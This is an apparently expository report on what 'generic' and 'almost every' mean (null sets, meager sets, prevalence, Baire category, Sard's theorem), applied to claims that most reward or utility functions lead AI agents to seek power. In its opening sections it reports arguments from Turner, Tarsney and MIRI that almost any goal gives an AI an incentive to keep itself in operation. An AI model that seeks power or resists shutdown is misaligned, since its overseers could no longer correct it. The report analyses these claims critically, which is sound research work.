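# "Almost all goals": topological genericity, measure and prevalence in claims about reward and utility functions

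## Null sets, meager sets and spaces of goals

In mathematics, a property is *generic*, or holds for *almost every* object, when the objects that lack it form a set small enough to ignore. Economists speak of generic economies, and physicists of generic values for the constants in their theories. Writers on artificial intelligence make similar claims, such as that almost any goal would lead a machine to behave in a particular way. "Small enough to ignore" has several exact definitions, which agree on many simple examples but can conflict on others, so such a claim is unclear unless its author specifies which definition is meant.

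A lemma in Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reads, "Optimal visit distributions are almost always unique." A visit distribution records how much of its time an agent spends in each state of its environment, with later time counting for less. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can. The lemma therefore means that almost every reward function leaves the agent with exactly one best way to spend its time. A paper on markets has a similarly worded title, *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025). A Walrasian equilibrium is a list of prices at which supply meets demand for every good. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why MIRI expects superhuman AI to end in catastrophe. It states that "for almost any goal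 an AI has," the AI is more likely to achieve the goal if it stays in operation. The version on the forum LessWrong, *The problem* (2025), states that "most possible goals an ASI could exhibit would be very bad for us", where an ASI is an artificial superintelligence.

Turner's "almost always" refers to volume. The "almost always" in the title about markets rests on a theorem about open sets that doesn't involve volume. MIRI gives no definition with its two sentences.

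### How a goal becomes a point

To say how large a set of goals is, one first needs a space of goals. Suppose an agent cares about three outcomes: coffee, tea and nothing to drink. A utility function gives each outcome a number, such as 0.9, 0.4 and 0, and those three numbers are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. With n outcomes, the space has n dimensions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats reward functions this way. Its environments are finite Markov decision processes, which are models made of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action moves the agent from one state to another. A reward function in the paper is a column of numbers, one per state, so the goal space is all of n-dimensional space, where n is the number of states.

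The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a cube instead. He assumes finitely many outcomes and utilities between 0 and 1. These bounds exclude no preferences, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes none of the agent's choices. For the same reason, different points can represent the same preferences. For example, (0.9, 0.4, 0) and (0.45, 0.2, 0) rank every gamble over the three drinks alike. Any measurement of goal space counts utility functions, so it counts some preferences many times.

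If the outcomes form a continuum, a finite list of numbers is not enough to describe every utility function. For example, if the outcome is the agent's share of a cake, any number from 0 to 1, a utility function is a curve over that interval, and the goal space is an infinite-dimensional space of curves. One common definition of the distance between two curves is the largest vertical gap between them. There are other definitions, and the choice can change which sets of goals count as large.

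### Sets with no volume

Lebesgue measure is the standard extension of length, area and volume to complicated sets in any number of dimensions. A set on the line is *null* if, for every positive number ε, we can cover it with countably many intervals (ones we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on) whose lengths add up to at most ε. The rational numbers (the fractions) are null. If we list them in some order and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and keep halving the length, the total is at most ε. The complement of a null set has *full measure*, so almost every real number is irrational.

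In the plane, the same definition works with squares and areas, and a straight line is null. A piece of the line one unit long fits inside n squares of side 1/n, whose combined area is 1/n, which can be made as small as we like by increasing n. With finitely many outcomes, then, "almost every goal" means that the exceptions have zero volume. Spaces of curves have no counterpart of Lebesgue measure, so mathematicians use a substitute called prevalence.

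### Sets with no room

The topological definitions use closeness rather than volume. A set is *open* if every point in it is the center of some ball that stays inside the set. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form an open set. A set is *dense* if every ball, however small, contains one of its members. The rationals are dense in the line because every interval contains a fraction. The line without the number 0 is both open and dense, and so is the plane without a straight line. This combination is attractive for goals because a goal in an open and dense set stays there after any small enough mistake in specifying it, and a goal outside can be brought in by an arbitrarily small change. Density alone is a much weaker sign that a set is typical, since the rationals and the irrationals are both dense and cannot both be typical.

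A set is *nowhere dense* if every ball contains a smaller ball that misses the set. The whole numbers are nowhere dense on the line, and a straight line is nowhere dense in the plane. The rationals are not nowhere dense on the line, because every interval contains some of them. They are *meager*, though, meaning that they are a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, each containing a single rational. The complement of a meager set, such as the set of irrationals, is *comeager*. Older texts call meager sets "first category", and many authors call comeager sets "residual".

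Countable unions matter because conditions on goals often come in infinite lists. Suppose an agent is indifferent between getting tea for certain and a lottery that gives coffee with probability p and nothing otherwise. For each p, the utility functions with this indifference form a plane in three-dimensional space. The union of these planes over all rational p between 0 and 1 is dense in the region where tea ranks between the other two outcomes, so it is not nowhere dense. It is still meager and null.

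Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, in *Prevalence* (1992), list four desirable properties of a notion of "negligible", all of which null sets have: a negligible set contains no ball, its subsets are negligible, its translates are negligible, and a countable union of negligible sets is negligible. For meager sets, the last three follow almost directly from the definition. The first takes more work to prove, and in some spaces it does not hold.

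### The Baire category theorem

By the Baire category theorem, the intersection of countably many open dense sets in a complete space is dense. A space is *complete* if every sequence whose points eventually all get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point of the space. René Baire proved the theorem for Euclidean space in 1899. A comeager set is one that contains such an intersection, so every comeager set in a complete space is dense.

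The proof starts with any open ball. The first open dense set contains a point of that ball, and because the set is open, a smaller closed ball fits inside both. The second open dense set contains a point inside this smaller ball, so a still smaller closed ball fits inside both. Repeating this with radii that shrink to zero gives nested balls whose centres form a Cauchy sequence. Because the space is complete, the centres converge to a point, which lies in all of the open dense sets and in the starting ball.

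In a space that is not complete, a generic property may not hold anywhere. In the space of rational numbers, for example, removing any one number leaves an open dense set. There are only countably many such sets, and no rational belongs to all of them, so every set of rationals is both meager and comeager. The goal spaces above avoid this problem because ordinary n-dimensional space, Tarsney's cube and the space of continuous curves under the largest-gap distance are all complete. In each of them, any countable collection of generic properties holds together for some goal in every neighbourhood.

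The Baire category theorem is a powerful tool for proving that strange objects exist. Banach used it to show that some continuous functions have no slope at any point, by proving that such functions form a comeager set among the continuous functions. A generic continuous utility function over shares of a cake therefore has no marginal utility anywhere, although economists routinely assume that marginal utility exists everywhere. The theorem guarantees that a comeager set is dense, but a dense set can still have low probability: as Hunt and colleagues note, an open dense set in n-dimensional space can have arbitrarily small volume.

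### "Almost all" and "most"

Suppose an agent can go left to outcome A or right to a second fork, where it chooses between B and C. Going right is strictly better whenever B or C has higher utility than A. This is a simpler analogue of the environments that Turner and colleagues study, in which one direction keeps more options open than the other.

A goal can be written as a triple of its values for A, B and C, in that order. Every goal close to (0, 1, 0) favours the right branch and every goal close to (1, 0, 0) favours the left, so the set of goals favouring each branch contains a ball. A set that contains a ball is neither null nor meager, so going right is neither optimal for almost every goal nor generically optimal. This would be true whether the right branch were better for 99.9% of the cube by volume or for 0.1% of it. Under either notion, a set of goals can only be classed as negligible,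 all but negligible, or neither, and everything that people ordinarily argue about under the word "most" falls into the last class.

In ordinary speech "most" means more than half, and defining half of a goal space requires a probability measure. On the cube, volume is one option. All of n-dimensional space has infinite volume, so it has no uniform distribution, and "two thirds of all reward functions" has no meaning there until someone chooses a distribution.

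The choice of distribution can change which branch most goals favour. If the three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility, so the right branch is better with probability 2/3. Now suppose A's utility is instead the largest of four such draws, while B's and C's are drawn as before. Each of the six draws is equally likely to be the highest, and only two belong to the right branch, so its probability of being better falls to 1/3. Most goals now favour going left, even though the same sets of goals have probability zero under both distributions.

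Tarsney reads the claim that most final goals favour something as a claim about a randomly drawn utility function. He rules out the second distribution by requiring the distribution to be *symmetric*, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probability unchanged. He argues that the distribution should express ignorance about the agent's goals, and ignorance gives no reason to favour A. Turner and colleagues instead take one reward function, form its *orbit* (all the reward functions obtained by permuting which states receive which rewards), and count how many members favour each option. With rewards 3, 2 and 1 on the three outcomes of the fork, there are six permutations, and four of them put the 3 on B or C. They note that this amounts to giving every member of an orbit equal weight, and that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

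That caveat applies to any measure on goal space, since machines get their goals from developers and training runs. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related objection that even if certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue them. Predicting what agents will do therefore requires further premises, even if the measure on goal space is well chosen.

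### Absolute continuity

People who disagree about the right distribution can often still agree on claims about null sets, which gives these claims an advantage over claims about fractions. A probability distribution is *absolutely continuous* if it gives probability zero to every null set. Equivalently, it has a density, whose integral over a region is the probability of that region. The uniform distribution on the cube is absolutely continuous, and so is a bell curve centred on any point. If the exceptions to a claim form a null set, the claim holds with probability one under all such distributions.

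With two outcomes, the goals that value both equally form the diagonal of a square. The diagonal has zero area, so it is a null set and has probability zero under any distribution with a density. Turner and colleagues use the n-dimensional version of this argument, and their results about ties explicitly assume absolute continuity. Tarsney makes a stronger assumption, which he calls *regularity*, that the density is positive at every point of the cube, on the grounds that no utility function can be ruled out in advance. Under his distributions, a set of goals has probability zero exactly when it has zero volume.

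Some reasonable distributions fail the test. A reward function that gives an agent 1 for winning a game and 0 for everything else is a single point where most outcomes tie, and a distribution concentrated on that point gives probability one to a null set. The same happens when a smooth formula with ten adjustable parameters computes the rewards for a million states. The reward functions it can produce form a set of at most ten dimensions in a million-dimensional space, and such a set has no volume.

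Adding noise fixes this, because the sum of any random reward function and an independent perturbation with a density has a density. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this idea for environments in which every state can reach every other. After a random perturbation of the rewards, the optimal actions are unique with probability one. A null-set claim about goals is therefore well supported when the process that produces the goals adds independent noise to every coordinate, and much less so when a person types in round numbers.

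### What "generic" means from here on

In this report, "generic" on its own means that a property holds on a comeager set, such as an open dense set in the simplest case. "Almost every" means that the property holds on a set of full measure or, in infinite-dimensional spaces, on a prevalent set. A "fraction" is always relative to a stated probability measure.

Published papers use these terms more loosely. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), a property holds "generically" when it holds on a prevalent set, which is the measure-like meaning. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* claims that "most" decision processes are non-degenerate, where the exceptions lie on hyperplanes and so are null. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* uses "almost always" to refer to an open and dense set of excess demand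 functions, which give the gap between demand and supply at each list of prices. When a paper departs from the convention, the text below keeps the paper's wording and gives its meaning alongside.

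## Sets large in one sense and negligible in the other

An open dense set can have very little volume, so a property can be generic and still improbable. The real line is even the union of two disjoint sets, one null and one meager. The null set is therefore comeager, although almost every number lies in the meager set. Oxtoby's textbook *Measure and Category* (1971) proves this in a few lines.

### Splitting the line

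The proof starts from a list of all the rational numbers. For each positive whole number j, let G_j be the union of open intervals around the rationals, where the interval around the i-th rational on the list has length 2^-(i+j). For a fixed j, these lengths add up to 2^-j. G_j is open because it is a union of open intervals, and dense because it contains every rational, so its complement is nowhere dense.

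Let B be the set of numbers that lie in every G_j. Each G_j covers B, and the total length 2^-j is as small as we like for large j, so B is null. Let A be the rest of the line. Each number in A is missing from at least one G_j, so A is a countable union of nowhere dense sets and therefore meager.

For j = 10, the interval around the first rational has length 2^-11, or about 0.0005, and each later interval is half as long as the one before. The lengths sum to 1/1024, which is less than 0.001. G_10 contains every fraction and meets every interval, however short, yet a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a probability below 0.001 of landing in it. The part of the unit interval outside G_10 has length greater than 0.999 but contains no interval.

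B contains uncountably many irrationals as well as the rationals, even though the intervals around each rational shrink to nothing as j grows. If B were countable, it would be meager. Its complement is also meager, so the line would be the union of two meager sets, which the Baire category theorem rules out because the line is complete. Which irrationals B contains depends on the order in which the rationals are listed.

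Every set of real numbers is therefore the union of a null set (its overlap with B) and a meager set (its overlap with A). If a set counts as negligible whenever it is null or meager, and the union of two negligible sets must also be negligible, then every set of real numbers is negligible.

The same construction works for goals. In a cube of utility functions, small balls around the points with rational coordinates take the place of the intervals. Oxtoby also proves a general version: if a metric space has a countable dense subset, any probability distribution on it that gives each single point probability zero splits the space into a meager set and a set of probability zero. This covers the space of continuous utility curves, which has a countable dense subset. Changing the distribution therefore can't remove the conflict. Suppose the null sets of some distribution on the cube were exactly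 the meager sets. Single points are meager, so each would have probability zero and the theorem would apply. Both the meager set and its complement would then have probability zero, making the total probability 0 instead of 1.

### Fat Cantor sets

The ordinary Cantor set is what remains of the unit interval after one deletes its open middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After n steps the remaining length is (2/3)^n, which shrinks to zero. The Cantor set is both null and nowhere dense. Smaller deletions give a *fat* Cantor set, which is nowhere dense but not null:

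| Step | Intervals deleted | Length of each | Total length remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/16 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/64 | 9/16 |
| n | 2^(n-1) | 4^-n | 1/2 + 2^-(n+1) |

The deleted intervals have total length 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2, so the remaining set has length 1/2. For every n, this set lies inside the 2^n separate pieces left after n steps, each shorter than 2^-n, so it can't contain an interval. It is also closed, because we deleted only open intervals, and a closed set that contains no interval is nowhere dense.

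Suppose an agent gives coffee a utility of 1, no drink a utility of 0, and tea some utility x in between. If x is uniformly distributed, it lies in the fat Cantor set with probability 1/2. An arbitrarily small change to x can take it out of the set, and a value outside the set stays outside after any small enough change. Lying outside the set is therefore generic, even though it has probability only 1/2. Making every deleted interval 50 times shorter leaves a set of length 0.99, so lying outside is still generic but has probability only 0.01. The union of countably many such sets, with lengths approaching 1, is a meager set of full measure in the unit interval.

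### Liouville numbers

Mathematicians designed the sets above to make the two notions disagree. The Liouville numbers, from number theory, are an older example of this disagreement. A number z is a *Liouville number* if it is irrational and, for every positive whole number n, some fraction p/q with q at least 2 lies within 1/q^n of it. One example is the decimal with a 1 in places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on (the factorials) and 0 everywhere else. Cutting it off after the sixth place gives a fraction with denominator q = 10^6 and an error of about 10^-24, or 1/q^4. Cutting it off after the 24th place gives q = 10^24 and an error of about 1/q^5. Joseph Liouville proved that such numbers are transcendental, meaning they solve no polynomial equation with integer coefficients.

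The Liouville numbers are comeager. For each n, the numbers within 1/q^n of some fraction p/q with q ≥ 2 form an open set that contains every rational. The Liouville numbers are the irrationals that belong to all of these sets.

The Liouville numbers are also null. Between 0 and 1 there are at most q + 1 fractions with denominator q, and the interval around each has length 2/q^n. The total length is therefore at most the sum of 2(q + 1)/q^n over all q from 2 upwards. This sum is less than 0.0015 for n = 12 and shrinks to zero as n grows. Oxtoby proves the stronger result that, for every positive power s, we can cover them with intervals whose lengths, raised to the power s, have as small a sum as we like. They therefore have Hausdorff dimension zero, the same as a single point.

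According to a message from Lasse Rempe quoted in *Category and Measure* (joeshipman, 2007), how well fractions approximate a number also matters in dynamics, where a generic rotation number and almost every rotation number lead to opposite behaviour near a fixed point.

### Coin tosses

An infinite run of fair coin tosses can be written as a sequence of 1s for heads and 0s for tails. In the standard topology on these sequences, two sequences are close if they agree for a long time at the start. A set of sequences is open if each sequence in it has a finite opening stretch that guarantees membership.

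By the strong law of large numbers, the frequency of heads converges to 1/2 with probability one. To prove it, let S be the number of heads in the first n tosses. The average value of (S − n/2)^4 is (3n² − 2n)/16. A nonnegative quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its average divided by t, so S/n differs from 1/2 by ε or more with probability at most 3/(16ε⁴n²). These bounds have a finite sum over n, so the probability that such a deviation happens after toss N shrinks to zero as N grows. The sequences that deviate by ε infinitely often therefore form a null set. The sequences whose frequency does not converge to 1/2 are the union of these null sets for ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and a countable union of null sets is null.

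Any finite opening can be continued so that the frequency of heads rises close to 1 and then falls close to 0. For example, if 50 of the first 100 tosses are heads, adding 9,900 heads raises the frequency to 99.5%, and adding 990,000 tails after that lowers it below 1%. So for each k, the sequences whose frequency exceeds 1 − 1/k at some point after toss k form an open dense set, and so do the sequences whose frequency falls below 1/k at some point after toss k. The intersection of all these sets is comeager, and in each of its sequences the frequency swings between values near 0 and values near 1 forever. The sequences with limiting frequency 1/2 are therefore meager. Density requires only that such continuations exist, even though a run of 9,900 heads has probability 2^-9,900.

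Some properties of a sequence of coin tosses, such as having a limiting frequency of 1/2, don't depend on any finite number of tosses. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, such a property has probability 0 or 1, if it has a probability at all. Oxtoby proves the topological counterpart, that the sequences with the property form either a meager or a comeager set, under a similar regularity condition. The two classifications can be opposite, since the sequences with a limiting frequency of 1/2 have probability 1 but form a meager set. Oxtoby knew of no general criterion for telling which theorems about measure have a true topological counterpart.

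The conflict also appears in algorithmic randomness, where a sequence is random if it passes every computable test of a certain kind. Calude, Marcus and Staiger (2003) note that the random sequences have constructive measure one but are constructively meager, and ask whether some other natural topology would make them large. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, a paper on probability forecasters by the philosopher Gordon Belot, uses meager sets of sequences.

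### Normal numbers

The binary digits of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 behave like fair coin tosses, so the same conflict occurs on the real line. A number is *normal* if, in every base b, each block of k digits appears with limiting frequency 1/b^k. In base 10, for example, each digit must appear a tenth of the time and each pair of digits a hundredth of the time. Émile Borel proved that almost every number is normal.

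*Hausdorff's forgotten proof that almost all numbers are normal* (2021) gives an elementary proof of the same theorem. The numbers that start with a given string of n digits in base r form an interval of length 1/r^n, so counting strings gives the total length of the set of numbers in which a digit's frequency after n places differs from 1/r by at least ε. As with the coin, the numbers with a wrong limiting frequency for some digit form a null set. A pair of decimal digits is a single digit in base 100, so repeating the argument in other bases and for shifted copies of the number handles longer blocks. This adds only countably many null sets.

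Normal numbers are common in this sense, but specific examples are harder to find. In 1933 David Champernowne proved that 0.123456789101112..., which lists the whole numbers in order, is normal in base 10.

Aveni and Leonetti (2021), in *Most numbers are not normal*, strengthen an earlier result by Lars Olsen about the topological side. For a comeager set of numbers, the digit frequencies come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values, in every base and for blocks of every length. A combination is possible if the frequencies sum to 1 and are consistent with each other. For example, pairs beginning with a 7 must be as frequent as pairs ending with one. The frequencies are also near each combination at a set of positions that does not have density zero. The proof resembles the one for coins. Any opening string can be extended with the digits of a number whose frequencies converge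 to the target combination, until the frequencies are close enough. The numbers that begin with the resulting string fill an interval.

As a result, mathematicians can make opposite claims about the same numbers and both be right. *Asymptotic mean of digits of the Q_s-representation of the fractional part* (2026) concludes from Borel's theorem that "almost all real numbers are normal", while *Non-normal numbers with respect to infinite Markov partitions* (2014) calls the non-normal ones "natural elements in the sense of topology". The 2026 paper also proves that the numbers whose digits have no long-run average form a null set, but by Aveni and Leonetti's theorem this set is comeager for ordinary decimal digits.

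### Stretching the line

A homeomorphism of an interval is a continuous map from the interval onto itself with a continuous inverse. It can stretch some parts of the interval and compress others. Open sets remain open and dense sets remain dense, so meager sets remain meager, but a null set can become a set of positive measure.

For the fat Cantor set, let h(x) be twice the total length of the deleted intervals to the left of x, including the part to the left of x when x is inside one. Then h increases strictly from 0 to 1, because the fat Cantor set contains no interval on which h could stay flat. The map doubles the length of every deleted interval, so the images of these intervals have total length 1 and the image of the fat Cantor set is null. The first gap, from 3/8 to 5/8, becomes the gap from 1/4 to 3/4. The image of the fat Cantor set is the set left by deleting the middle half of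 each piece at every step, and the length remaining after n steps is (1/2)^n.

Oxtoby proves that, given any meager set in the unit interval, a generic homeomorphism maps it to a null set, even if the original set has full measure. Other homeomorphisms map the Cantor set, which is null, to a set of length 1/2. Lebesgue measure therefore contains information about scale that the topology doesn't. Oxtoby also proves that a set on the line is meager if and only if some homeomorphism maps it into a countable union of closed null sets.

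More regular changes of scale do preserve null sets. If a map never multiplies distances by more than a factor K, it takes intervals of total length ε to intervals of total length at most Kε, so it takes null sets to null sets. If its inverse has such a bound too, sets of positive length keep positive length. Two people who describe the same goals in coordinates related by such a map will therefore agree on which sets of goals are null. If they share only a topology, they will agree on which sets are meager but may disagree about which are null.

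The same stretching can be described as a change of distribution. If we draw y uniformly and take the x with h(x) = y, then x has density 2 on the deleted intervals and 0 on the fat Cantor set. This distribution gives positive probability to every interval but none to a set of length 1/2. Tarsney's regularity assumption excludes it by requiring a positive density at every point. A homeomorphism that maps a full-measure meager set to a null set yields a distribution that also gives positive probability to every interval and none to any single point, but has no density because it gives probability one to a null set. For any generic property of numbers in the unit interval, some distribution gives positive probability to every subinterval and probability one to the property, even though the property may have probability zero under the uniform distribution.

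### The Erdős–Sierpiński duality

Null sets and meager sets on the line share the four properties that Hunt and colleagues list, and both classes include every countable set and some uncountable ones. The Erdős–Sierpiński theorem explains part of the resemblance, but it assumes the continuum hypothesis, which states that every uncountable set of real numbers has as many members as the whole line. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute this hypothesis.

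Wacław Sierpiński proved in 1934 that, if the continuum hypothesis holds, there is a one-to-one map of the line onto itself under which a set is meager exactly when its image is null. Paul Erdős showed in 1943 that the map can be chosen to be its own inverse, so that it also takes null sets to meager sets. The proof divides the line into uncountably many pieces so that a set is meager exactly when countably many of the pieces cover it. It then divides the line a second time in the same way for null sets, and matches the pieces of the two divisions. The first match exchanges the meager set A with its complement, the null set B.

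It follows that, under the continuum hypothesis, a theorem stated only in terms of null sets, meager sets and pure set theory stays true when "null" and "meager" are swapped. But this duality doesn't imply that a set small in one sense is small in the other, since the map takes A, which has full measure, to a null set. The standard axioms alone can't prove that such a map exists, as Bartoszyński points out in *A note on duality between measure and category*.

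The duality map also does not preserve most of the structure that makes the real line useful. *Luzin's (N) and randomness reflection* (2020) includes a proof that if a measurable function takes null sets to meager sets, its range is meager. The duality map reaches every number, so it is neither measurable nor continuous. Bartoszyński proves that no such map preserves addition on the space of coin-toss sequences (added toss by toss, with 1 + 1 = 0), and Balka (2012), in *Duality between measure and category in uncountable locally compact abelian Polish groups*, extends the result to a class of groups including the real line. The duality principle therefore doesn't cover theorems that involve adding numbers or shifting sets. *Topological Erdős similarity conjecture and strong measure zero sets* (2024) uses the duality to find conjectures and notes that the dual of a theorem often needs its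 own proof.

By Fubini's theorem, if a set in the plane is null, then almost every vertical line meets it in a null set. The Kuratowski–Ulam theorem is the analogue for category, in which all vertical lines except a meager set of them meet a given meager set in a meager set. Both let us examine a property of goals one utility at a time, as long as we use either measure or category throughout. Oxtoby derives the plane version of the Kuratowski–Ulam theorem from Fubini's by stretching each axis separately until a given meager set becomes null, but he saw no similar way to derive Fubini's theorem from the other.

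## Where the two notions agree: equations in finitely many dimensions

The sets in the previous section all involve infinitely many conditions, but the exceptions to a claim about goals usually come from a few equations. For example, an agent is indifferent between coffee and tea when the two have equal utility, and ties between policies in a Markov decision process are also described by equations. With finitely many outcomes, exceptions of this kind are almost always negligible in both senses.

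### Zeros of polynomials and analytic functions

A function is *real-analytic* if, near each point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions. If a real-analytic function on a connected open region is not zero everywhere, its *zero set* (the points where it equals zero) is closed, null and nowhere dense.

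The proof that the zero set is null starts with one variable. A nonzero analytic function on an interval has isolated zeros, so it has only countably many. Now take an analytic function f(x, y) on a rectangle and a point (a, b) where it isn't zero. As a function of x alone, f(x, b) is analytic and nonzero at a, so it has countably many zeros. For every other x, f(x, y) is nonzero at y = b, so as a function of y it also has countably many zeros. The zero set therefore meets all but countably many vertical lines in a countable set, and by Fubini's theorem its area is zero. *Regularity of invariant densities for random switching between two linear odes* (2024) uses the same argument to go from m − 1 variables to m.

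*The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) uses calculus instead. At each zero, some partial derivative of some order is nonzero, since otherwise the power series there would vanish and so would the whole function. So each zero lies on a surface where the function, or one of its derivatives, is zero but has a nonzero gradient. Countably many such pieces of surface cover the zero set, and each has zero volume.

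The zero set is closed because the function is continuous. Since it is also null, it is nowhere dense. Every closed null set is nowhere dense, because a closed set that is dense in some ball contains the whole ball and so has positive volume. The set must be closed for this to hold, since the rationals are null but dense. The converse is false, since fat Cantor sets are closed and nowhere dense but have positive measure.

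With these facts, one example is enough to prove a claim about almost every object. For example, a square matrix is invertible unless its determinant is zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the entries, and the identity matrix has determinant 1, so almost every matrix is invertible and invertibility is generic. The same argument gives the earlier result about ties, because the product of the differences between all pairs of utilities is a polynomial that is zero exactly when two outcomes tie.

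### Polynomial inequalities

Most claims about goals also involve inequalities. In the earlier fork example, going right is strictly better when B > A or C > A. Any set we can describe with finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not", either contains a ball or is negligible in both senses.

To prove this, we split the set into finitely many pieces, each given by some equations and some strict inequalities. If a piece has an equation that doesn't hold everywhere, the piece lies inside the zero set of a nonzero polynomial. If it has only strict inequalities, it is open, so it is empty or contains a ball.

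The two notions also agree when a goal must meet every condition on a countable list of such conditions. If the exceptions to one condition contain a ball, the property is neither generic nor true of almost every goal. Otherwise the exceptions to each condition are null and meager, and so is their union. The notions can disagree when a goal needs to meet only one condition on an infinite list, as with the set G_10 from the previous section, which is a union of infinitely many intervals.

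### Sard's theorem and transversality

Many equations have the form f(x) = c, where the constant c can vary. A *critical value* of a smooth function f is a value that f takes at a point where its derivative is zero, and every other number is a *regular value*. For f(x) = x³ − 3x, the derivative is zero at 1 and −1, so the critical values are −2 and 2. The equation has three solutions when c is strictly between −2 and 2 and one when c is outside that range, and in both cases a small change in c moves the solutions only slightly. When c = 2, the solutions are 2 and −1, and at −1 the graph touches the height 2 without crossing it. Raising c slightly removes the solution at −1, and lowering c slightly splits it in two.

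By Sard's theorem, the critical values of a smooth function form a null set. The proof is short in one variable. Divide the unit interval into N equal pieces. Because the derivative is continuous, its size on any piece that contains a critical point is at most some ε that shrinks to zero as N grows. The function maps each such piece into an interval of length at most ε/N, so the critical values have total length at most ε. They also form a closed set, and a closed null set is nowhere dense. On the whole line, the critical values are a countable union of such sets, so they are null and meager. The theorem also covers functions from n dimensions to m dimensions that have more than n − m continuous derivatives (and at least one). A point is critical in this case if the derivative there does not map onto all m dimensions. Gérard Debreu used Sard's theorem to study market equilibria.

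The parametric transversality theorem extends this to equations F(x, t) = 0 with unknowns x and parameters t. If changing x and t together can move F in every direction at every solution, then for almost every fixed t, changing x alone can do so at every solution. The proof applies Sard's theorem to the map that sends each solution (x, t) to t.

For example, let u and v be smooth utility curves over shares x of a cake, and let F(x, t) = u(x) + t − v(x). Changing t always changes F, so the theorem applies to any such curves. For almost every t, the raised curve u + t crosses v, rather than just touching it, wherever they meet. Now let w be a third smooth curve. Requiring u + t to meet v at the same share where u + s meets w gives two equations in one unknown. Changing x alone can't move two quantities independently, so for almost every pair (s, t) no such share exists.

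### Smooth functions with large zero sets

A smooth function has derivatives of every order but need not be analytic, and any closed set is the zero set of some smooth function. For each interval (a, b) deleted in constructing a fat Cantor set, the function that equals exp(−1/((x − a)(b − x))) inside the interval and 0 outside is smooth, because all its derivatives shrink to zero at the endpoints. If each of these functions is multiplied by a small enough positive constant, their sum g and the sums of their derivatives converge uniformly, so g is smooth. Within the unit interval, g is zero exactly on the fat Cantor set, so an x drawn uniformly from that interval satisfies g(x) = 0 with probability 1/2.

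The derivative of g is zero on the fat Cantor set, so 0 is a critical value. This is consistent with Sard's theorem because a single number is a null set. For almost every c, the equation g(x) = c has finitely many solutions in the unit interval, but Sard's theorem can't show that the solutions of g(x) = 0 in particular form a null set. It is therefore not enough to show that exceptional goals solve a smooth equation. One also needs to show that the equation is analytic and not always true, or that zero is a regular value, in which case the solutions form a surface with no volume.

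### Near-violations in causal inference

Even when the exceptions are null, the points close to them can fill much of the space. Statisticians have studied this in causal discovery, which aims to reconstruct a diagram of causes and effects from data. Many causal discovery algorithms, including the popular PC algorithm, test which variables are independent, sometimes with other variables held fixed. They assume *faithfulness*, which means that the only independences are those the diagram implies. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives an example of a violation in which opening a window lets in cold air and also signals a thermostat to turn up the heating. If the two effects cancel exactly, the window has no net effect on the room's temperature.

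Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, study linear models with Gaussian noise. Their smallest example has three variables, where X₁ affects X₂ with strength a and X₃ with strength b, and X₂ affects X₃ with strength c. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is b + ac, so the two are independent when b = −ac. There are six such covariances, counting those with the third variable held fixed, and each is a nonzero polynomial in a, b and c. The unfaithful models, where at least one of these covariances is zero, therefore lie on six surfaces in a cube and form a null set.

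With n observations, however, sampling error is roughly 1/√n, and an algorithm can't distinguish a correlation much smaller than that from zero. Uhler and colleagues therefore measure the models in which some correlation that should be nonzero is at most a threshold λ. They draw each strength uniformly between −1 and 1. In a tree with p variables there are p − 1 arrows, and a strength below λ in size on any one of them is enough for a near-violation. Each strength is that small with probability λ, so the near-violations fill at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1) of the space. Diagrams with more routes between variables have more surfaces, and their lower bounds are higher. For ten variables, the formulas give:

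| Diagram | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Single loop (ignoring arrow directions) | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| Two variables linked through eight others | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

They also simulated random diagrams of ten variables with an average of two neighbours each. The share of near-violations was almost 100% for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about 70% for λ = 0.001, which corresponds to a million observations if the threshold is 1/√n. Excluding weak effects reduced the share a lot for trees but hardly at all for the diagrams with many parallel routes, where strong effects can still cancel. These figures depend on drawing the strengths from a uniform distribution. All the surfaces pass through the point where every strength is zero, so a bell curve centred there would give more near-violations, and a distribution concentrated on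 strong effects would give fewer.

*Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (2012) refines these estimates by looking at places where a surface crosses itself or has a sharp point. Such places can make values near zero more likely. If x and y are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, then |x| is at most 0.01 with probability 1%, but |xy| is at most 0.01 with probability 5.6%, because the zero set of xy is two lines that cross. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) compares strong faithfulness with a weaker assumption called k-triangle-faithfulness. Uhler and colleagues had noted that methods based on the weaker assumption have the drawback of returning "undecidable" in some cases.

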